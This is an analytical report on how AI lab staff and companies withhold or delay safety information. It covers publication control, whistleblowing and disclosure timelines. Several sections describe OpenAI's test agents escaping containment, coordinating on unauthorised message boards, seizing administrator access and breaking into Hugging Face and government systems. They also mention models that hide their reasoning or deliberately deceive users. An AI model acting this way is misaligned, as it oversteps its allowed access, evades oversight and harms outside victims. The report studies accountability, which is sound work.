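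Labs also decide which research their staff may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company had become more reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers about security flaws, but first gave the affected developers a chance to fix them.

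WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was under growing pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued in an internal message that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems, not just publish papers about them. OpenAI said the team did rigorous analysis and that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research.

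In both cases the companies accept that they control publication but dispute the alleged motive. The evidence that they suppressed unwelcome results comes mostly from unnamed staff and one named former employee, so it is suggestive at best. Researchers whose employer blocks a paper have written up their findings and given them to their managers, so they have not kept silent in the usual sense, but outsiders won't know that a paper is missing.

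### Jobs, loyalty and rivals

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher who upsets one of them might worry that the others won't hire them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency. Among AI workers who explained why they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned losing equity or vesting.

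This shows that people fear a blacklist, not that one exists. Jan Leike's case is some evidence against one. He led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, publicly accused the company of neglecting safety, and joined Anthropic before the end of the month. A well-known researcher's criticism of one lab may even appeal to its competitors. But a junior engineer or contractor has much less bargaining power and may also depend on an employer for a visa.

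Fear of dismissal has a firmer basis, but individual cases are hard to judge. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections played no part and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her colleagues may not know either. But they saw her object and then lose her job within weeks, and Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts that some of them will conclude that speaking up could get them fired.

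Loyalty can keep employees from speaking publicly even if they never feel afraid. Liguori stayed for more than a year after she first objected to the Israeli contract, because she saw value in fighting from the inside. She wrote to her team, asked to discuss the contract in a meeting and shared news articles on internal channels. A senior manager refused the meeting request, and posts that contained the word "genocide" were deleted for "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive against a deal with the Pentagon. The public would have heard little from her during those months, even though she objected repeatedly at work.

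Staff may also believe that criticism of their lab helps a more reckless one. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. An employee who accepts that argument could reasonably worry that a damaging disclosure would send customers and talent to a worse competitor. The same reasoning can discourage employees from resigning, because their replacements may care less about safety.

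Loyalty to an employer is a plausible reason for silence, but no study has measured its effect on lab staff. The open letter of July 2026 is consistent with it. Nearly 1,400 employees asked for a slower pace across the industry, which would not put their own employer at a disadvantage. But signing together also made retaliation harder, so we can't tell from the letter whether loyalty or fear otherwise keeps staff silent.

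None of these pressures works on everyone. When Google agreed the Pentagon deal, Alex Turner, a research scientist still employed at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also described terms of the contract, including that Google could not veto how the government used its models. He criticised the company under his own name despite its non-disparagement clause.

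### Surveys of lab staff

The available surveys do not give a usable figure for the share of lab employees who know how to report a concern and trust the process.

Movchan Agency's survey found that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. But "AI workers" is a much wider group than frontier lab staff, and an employee who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count the same as one who hid a dangerous test result. The figure is also not unusual. When Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people from ordinary businesses, 34 of them (85%) remembered keeping quiet about a problem.

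Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of AI employees, run by a group called OAISIS, that addressed the question more directly. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another thought that an anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to deal with an urgent concern, but would have preferred a structured channel. Wilson and colleagues left the numbers for later publication, so these answers show how some employees reason but not how many reason that way.

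OAISIS has since become the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and has designed a new survey with Coventry University. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how labs evaluate concerns and the channels for disclosure. Respondents can skip any question, including the name of their employer.

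Anonymity makes it hard to check that respondents work at a lab. AIWI plans to screen them using its recruitment links, questions only an insider could answer, and patterns in how they complete the form. On its page, AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion, which a wary employee might notice. Because people choose whether to respond, the results could err in either direction. Those with a grievance have more reason to take part, while those most afraid of their employer may stay away. AIWI says it will publish a report.

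Researchers at the University of Manchester studied AI engineers in general and concluded that engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

Much of the other evidence comes from a small circle of campaigners. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, co-wrote both the Wilson and the Sayidali papers. He also wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece about OpenAI's latest firings. Campaigners hear from people who seek their help, so they are likely to meet a larger share of frightened employees than a random sample would contain. Agreement among these campaigners is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

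AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders who raised concerns. It observed that over twelve months, anonymous disclosures through journalists far outpaced public ones. An anonymous leak can hurt the company as much as a signed one, so fear of a lawsuit or a ruined career probably explains the anonymity better than loyalty does.

### What secrecy can justify

Labs have good reasons to keep some information private. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its safeguards. A precise description of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone make it. Training methods are expensive to develop, and a leak could give them to competitors for free. A complaint about a colleague may be false, as the dispute over the Chester nurse shows, so publishing it could ruin an innocent person.

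Executives also fear that broad protection would let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, according to Transformer. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have used this argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections, although Anthropic openly supported California's. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what outside evaluators publish because of worries about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

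The more employees a lab has, the stronger the case for some limits on what they can publish. Suppose 200 employees know a dangerous technical detail, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will publish it, so the detail can get out even if most of them have excellent judgement.

But this argument applies to telling the public, not to telling a regulator. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about trade secrets. An employee can often report that a model failed a safety test without revealing how the company trained it, and can give any sensitive evidence to officials in confidence. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of whistleblowers who had revealed trade secrets. American law already protects people who disclose a trade secret confidentially to the government or a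 lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So this protection, too, leaves out an engineer with evidence of a danger that breaks no law.

The restrictions differ in how well these reasons support them:

| Restriction | What it can legitimately protect | Where the justification runs out |
|---|---|---|
| NDA | Weights, security details, hazardous methods, trade secrets, colleagues' privacy | When it blocks confidential reports to a regulator |
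| Divided projects | Secrets that a spy or a careless colleague could pass on | When nobody independent of the project can check its safety |
| Approval before publication | Time to fix a flaw or remove a hazardous detail | When reviewers stop a result because it is embarrassing |
| Non-disparagement clause | The company's reputation | An NDA already protects the secrets |
| Ban on mentioning the agreement | The company's reputation | It hides from outsiders that former staff cannot speak freely |

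The hardest cases involve information that is both embarrassing and hazardous. If a safeguard against biological misuse fails, the public has an interest in knowing, but attackers who learn only that it failed will know where to look. A lab can reasonably ask to delay disclosure while it repairs the fault. But unless someone outside the lab knows about the failure, nobody can tell whether the lab is using the delay to fix the safeguard or to avoid bad publicity.

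## What did AI lab staff know before the public did?

The public has learned several facts about safety at AI labs weeks, months or even years after someone inside knew them. The cases below all became public, so they can show that delays happen and what ends them, but not how common delays are. Dyck and colleagues estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected, but nobody has made a similar estimate for AI labs. Almost all the cases concern OpenAI, which may have kept more from the public than its rivals did, or may just have had more leaks, lawsuits and press attention.

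Each delay starts when someone at the lab learns of the incident, because a lab can't disclose one that none of its staff has noticed. In 2026, OpenAI found several incidents only by reviewing records of old tests.

### Three facts that reached newspapers in 2024

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting that April, and they also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months later. According to the newspaper, executives kept it private because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to have no link to a foreign government.

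Those are fair reasons not to alarm customers. But anyone judging whether OpenAI could keep its models from spies needed to know that someone had already partly broken in. For 15 months, outsiders would naturally have assumed that nobody had. Hundreds of employees could have corrected that assumption and didn't, so their silence was very poor evidence that nothing had happened.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo after the break-in, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders had little evidence beyond the two accounts.

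In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Until then, an outsider who had heard of the safety board would have assumed that it reviewed every test on the public.

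The third fact came out much sooner. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and said the model scored no higher than "medium" risk under its safety framework. Two months later The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. One of its unnamed sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In May, outsiders knew the test result but not how little time the testers had. The result may still have been right, since nobody has shown that a longer test would have changed it.

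### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's independent directors, like the part-time directors of NHS hospitals, relied on managers for much of their information. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples, and rumours of a dangerous breakthrough spread within days. In this case the board's silence probably made outsiders more worried than the facts justified.

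Six months after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, said on a podcast that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause the dismissal. Both could be right, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive without thinking a particular product is dangerous.

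The directors also learned about the test in India by chance. In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee asked a director about it after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Even after that conversation, the public did not learn of the test until 2024.

In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever said he had not raised it with Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. Journalists had already described the memo, but Sutskever's own sworn account came almost two years after the dismissal.

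The testimony also made the memo less credible. Sutskever said that most of its evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and admitted relying on second-hand information he had not checked. Anyone who read only the memo would have trusted it too much. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might never have learned this.

### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models, running as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

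KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. Cyber Daily quoted the company as saying that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Most readers that week would probably have suspected criminals or a foreign government.

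OpenAI did not suspect itself either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. According to its August technical report, it did so as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to examine one of their own tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

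OpenAI deserves some credit for delaying only one day. But the secret would have been difficult to keep, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Readers could reasonably conclude that the models had suddenly misbehaved in July and that OpenAI had caught them within days. They did not yet know about three earlier warnings, which OpenAI set out in full on 26 August:

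- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after a service that the agents relied on had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents began the activity that led to the attack.

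According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. But responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs, and says it has since written clearer rules on when to escalate concerns and who can stop a test.

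It is hard to say whether this was silence. OpenAI's summary leaves open whether the team in May raised an alarm that had no effect or never raised one. The June alert did reach people who could have acted, but they judged it less serious than it was. They may have had good reason, since agents in a hacking test are expected to do alarming things. Either way, the public could not have known in July about the warnings, and it seems some of OpenAI's leaders could not have either.

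#### What each party released, and when

For about a month, outsiders learned more about the hack from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive wanted the details released so that others could study them. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. OpenAI contributed to that report and added seven bullet points to its own announcement, while promising a fuller account after its review (Fortune, 2026).

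OpenAI had some reason to wait, because its investigators were still working out what had happened and other companies needed time to fix the security flaws that the agents had found. But the July posts also left out a breach that its responders already knew about, in which agents had gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. The company described that breach in early August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

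The early accounts also partly misled outsiders about the motive for the intrusion. OpenAI first announced that the models had set out to obtain the solutions to their test. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general repeated this in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), describing the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, outside investigators concluded that the models had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored. The attorneys general had relied on the best public information available when they wrote.

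#### METR's investigation

Those investigators were two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. It also gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models to get through all the data, and warned that they might not have caught all of the models' mistakes.

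OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and the later breach of its own computers. The parties also agreed that the investigators would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, although according to the report, it removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where noted. The private version directly quoted more than a hundred snippets of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty.

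As a result, nobody independent examined which employees had known about the warnings and what they had done about them. The closest thing to an answer is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues write that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This could mean more people noticed the problem at the time than the single team OpenAI mentions. But these researchers spoke after the attack, so they may have learned about the earlier boards from the company's review.

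The investigators also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An outside evaluator that needs a lab's permission to return has some of the same reasons for caution as an employee.

In late July, just before the visit began, METR called for broader investigations than this one. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

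### The Australian breaches

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records for other cases of agents affecting outsiders. In mid-August it learned that agents had probably broken into Australian government websites. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Agents had entered the portal on 18 June while gathering data for an ordinary task, and saw some non-public files but no individual medical records.

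On 10 September, OpenAI told Medicare about its agents' breaches of Australian government websites in an email to a general government inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public on 23 September and complained about the delay and the email. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company apologised six days later. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first so that it could give the government a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

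The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach nearly three months after it happened and about four weeks after OpenAI first suspected it. Only those four weeks can count as silence, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have known before then. Albanese's complaint about three months therefore covers two failures, slow detection and slow disclosure.

Those four weeks still matter because OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident in the middle of them. By then it already suspected that its agents had broken into a foreign government's systems, but anyone who read the account on 26 August might have thought the worst was now public.

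On 24 September, *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarised a New York Times report on attempts to get into four government and university data systems in May and June. The targets were Australia's Medicare portal, another Australian health agency, a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and Data USA, a public store of employment and education data. The attempts on the two American systems apparently failed. OpenAI confirmed all four attempts. By 26 September, OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites, and Altman described its review as "extensive and ongoing" (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical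 and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet months had passed before it found or disclosed them.

OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Australian case has some merit, because a company that reports every suspicion at once will sometimes be wrong and may cause needless alarm. But the victim of a possible break-in can check its systems and change its passwords before anybody has a full account, which is a good argument for telling the victim early even if the public has to wait.

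### More than 80 losses of control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company had recently told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

On 28 July OpenAI had written that its review was finding "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed credentials. That may be consistent with the later figure of 80, which covers every loss of control that OpenAI knew about by November. The July statement covered only one kind of misconduct and what the review had found by then. Still, someone who relied on it would have expected far fewer incidents than OpenAI eventually counted. The figure of 80 also shows little about severity, because an agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that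 broke into another company might each count as one loss of control.

Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge every major lab had identified.

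The two sides also give different accounts of how the attack was discovered. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published reports say that its monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and that its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Emails from those two days would probably settle the matter, and California can demand them if the case goes forward.

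Until a court has tested the evidence, a complaint is only one side's version. The Florida Attorney General alleges in another lawsuit that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside the company. In a private lawsuit, a woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her alleges that the company ignored three warnings about him. One was its own automated flag, which had classified his activity as involving "mass-casualty weapons", according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing her claims and had suspended the relevant accounts. Neither claim should count as another case of inside knowledge that reached the public late until documents support it.

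### What ended each delay

| Fact | Known inside | Public | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without safety board approval | Late 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 months | Former employee, through a newspaper |
| An intruder copied material from OpenAI's staff forum | By April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months | Unnamed insiders, through a newspaper |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | May 2024 | July 2024 | About 2 months | Unnamed insiders, through a newspaper |
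| Staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack | Late May 2026 | August 2026 | Up to 3 months | OpenAI, after the attack |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 day | OpenAI, after the victim's announcement |
| Agents had breached Australian government websites | Mid-August 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 5 to 6 weeks | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | Unclear | 16 November 2026 | Unclear | California's lawsuit |

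The attacks on outsiders became public within weeks of OpenAI learning about them. Facts about how the companies tested and protected their models took two to 18 months to come out. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and by 2026 officials and reporters were watching OpenAI much more closely than in 2023. But the difference makes sense, because a victim has its own records of an attack and can talk about it without risking a job at the lab. When a lab skips a review or rushes a test, usually only its staff and close partners know.

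In the three older cases, the public therefore depended on insiders who would talk to a reporter. Lawsuits can uncover the same kind of information without a willing insider, but Sutskever testified almost two years after the events he described, and only because Musk had sued for reasons of his own.

Labs sometimes volunteer bad news that outsiders could not have discovered. OpenAI did so within a day in August, when it warned about Astra's hacking abilities. Smalley and Greig report that on 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns about the model's tendency to deceive users deliberately. OpenAI could have dropped the model without explanation, and outsiders would probably have assumed an ordinary delay or a commercial decision.

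Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed its three hacking incidents, but it has not named the organisations affected. They may prefer to stay anonymous, and naming them could attract other attackers. But Hugging Face's own report let outsiders compare the victim's account with the lab's, which isn't possible when outsiders don't know who the victims are.

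## Do the staff who speak out give a fair picture?

The news in 2026 gave some reason to doubt that AI lab staff keep quiet. More than a thousand of them signed a public letter about the dangers of their own work, senior researchers wrote that AI might kill everyone, and others told a reporter that their companies had models too dangerous to release. One could argue that people this outspoken would surely mention a hidden hazard if they knew of one. If so, the absence of specific warnings is more reassuring than the earlier sections suggest.

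### Five months of warnings

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case the world ever needs one. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although some news reports described the letter that way.

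The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. The list grew to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, and to nearly 1,400 by September.

The companies largely welcomed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signed was agreeing with management, so the letter is poor evidence that staff feel free to dissent.

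Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had researched AI training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were locked in a race. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks, but he did not accuse Anthropic of currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

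Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. CNN reported his figure as under 10%, but Nolan and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) both quote the post itself. Hubinger soon added that present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *'Gambling with our lives'* reported Anthropic's response that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and that it builds its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

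David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in October after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this method guarantees failures which grow as models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports his proposal that AI labs work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its test systems, improving live monitoring, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

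*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources on the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more time for security.

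### How much of it can outsiders check?

These statements contain a great deal of fear, a fair amount of criticism and very few facts that an outsider could check.

| Statement | General fear | Criticism of culture or management | Specific facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter and its first 70 comments | Most of the content | A few comments about commercial pressure | No undisclosed incident or failed test |
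| Coxon | Most of the content | Both companies are racing | Executives sound calmer in the press than in private |
| Hubinger and Marks | Most of the content | Marks: labs keep building because of commercial pressure | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Robinson | Some | Most of the content | A training run continued for hours after an alert |
| Mills's sources | Much of the content | Executives are out of touch | Models hide their reasoning, but with no model, test or date named |

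Robinson came closest to disclosing an incident. He wrote that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alert but did not stop the model, and somebody ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. These details come from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that retells the essay in a sensational style, but they are precise enough for OpenAI to check against its logs.

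A few of the letter's commenters described their own work. The head of pretraining at Anthropic, who runs the first and largest stage of training, wrote that models do more of that work every month, including designing experiments. A colleague wrote that he no longer writes code. These first-hand observations are useful, but they mostly confirm what Anthropic had already disclosed. It had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

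Earlier departures were just as mixed. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but gave no specific reason for leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and the danger that ChatGPT would manipulate users. Her complaint was much more specific, but it concerned a business strategy, not a hidden test result.

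The timing of the July letter allows a rough test of whether outspoken staff would reveal a hidden problem. The letter came out a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and about four weeks before the company disclosed that some staff had seen warning signs in May and June. On the first day, 330 OpenAI employees signed, but none of the 70 public comments mentioned those signs. One commenter, from Meta, cited the attack, which was already in the news.

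The signatories may not have known about the earlier signs, and few people would use a comment on a petition to reveal an incident their employer is still investigating. But all this public worry did not mean that OpenAI's staff were holding nothing back. Research on ordinary workplaces shows that people who often speak up about some matters can stay silent about others.

### The complaint about the 2024 signatories

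Critics made a similar complaint about the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said readers who wanted startling allegations would be disappointed. The only specific complaint it found in The New York Times' coverage was Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4, which Microsoft still denied at the time. It also criticized the signatories for saying little about how a lab should develop AI safely.

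Platformer also gave the obvious reply, that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. This is plausible, because even the former staff whom OpenAI had released from the ban on criticism were not free to share confidential information. Someone under an NDA can say "I am afraid of what we are building" far more easily than "the model failed this test on this date". Outsiders should therefore expect to hear general fear from such people, whether or not they know of a specific danger.

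For the same reason, outsiders can't treat vagueness as a sign that a signatory is keeping a secret. Some signatories had no secret to tell. Neel Nanda said in 2024 that he had none, and he signed again in 2026. The 2026 letter also asked for a policy, and its signatories could argue for it without describing any incident.

Kokotajlo's complaint shows why one specific claim can be more useful than pages of general warnings. Microsoft later confirmed its main point, so readers who had dismissed the letter as thin would have rejected a claim that proved largely correct.

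### Who speaks, and what they can see

Coxon and Robinson spoke as they left, while Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic. The letter was open to current employees, and Mills's sources included people outside the companies. Former staff can criticise an employer more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and those who resign in protest are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay.

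Many of the named critics are safety staff. They see more of the tests than most employees do, and many took the job because they already feared the technology. Coxon, however, worked on training. He was also fairly junior, whereas Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases and so knew what they included and left out.

The letter drew on a much wider group. Its first-day signatories include recruiters, account executives and a content producer, as well as chief scientists and safety researchers. Their worries may be sincere, but a recruiter is unlikely to have seen a failed containment test. More such signatures make the letter more impressive but add little information about hazards.

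The letter also drew unevenly on the companies. Anthropic supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, and all other employers together 18. Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic, though most of their staff don't work on AI. The letter therefore shows that concern is common at Anthropic and OpenAI but provides little evidence about the labs whose staff hardly appear on it. Those labs could have calmer employees, more frightened ones, or fewer people who heard about the letter.

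Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Nearly half the signatories of the 2024 letter did the same, but that letter criticised the companies, whereas this one had their support. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity or online abuse rather than hide their views from their managers. Even so, people who won't put their names to a letter their own chief executive has signed seem unlikely to reveal an incident he wants to keep private.

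### Reasons to think the picture is too dark

Employees who are content have little reason to write, so outsiders hear less from them. Even among those who signed the letter, one Anthropic employee wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Colleagues who were less worried than these two presumably did not sign.

The number of anonymous sources in a news report is also a poor guide to how many employees share their view. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had 8,000 employees between them (an invented figure) and only 1% thought the strongest models were unsafe to release. That would be 80 people, enough to supply two dozen sources. Mills's report is good evidence that some people close to these models are worried, but it can't show whether "many" means 5% of staff or 50%.

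Some critics go further and call the warnings promotion. According to Axios, they argue that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour large, established firms. A warning that AI might overpower humanity does imply that the product is powerful, and the companies had a lot of money at stake. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was seeking a stock market listing at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

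Marketing could explain why executives tolerate or encourage general warnings. It explains much less well why Robinson's essay portrays his employer as careless, or why sources say that a company may never be able to sell its best models. A former employee who still holds shares would lose money if investors believed either claim. A company can also profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason for outsiders to look for other evidence but doesn't show that the danger is invented.

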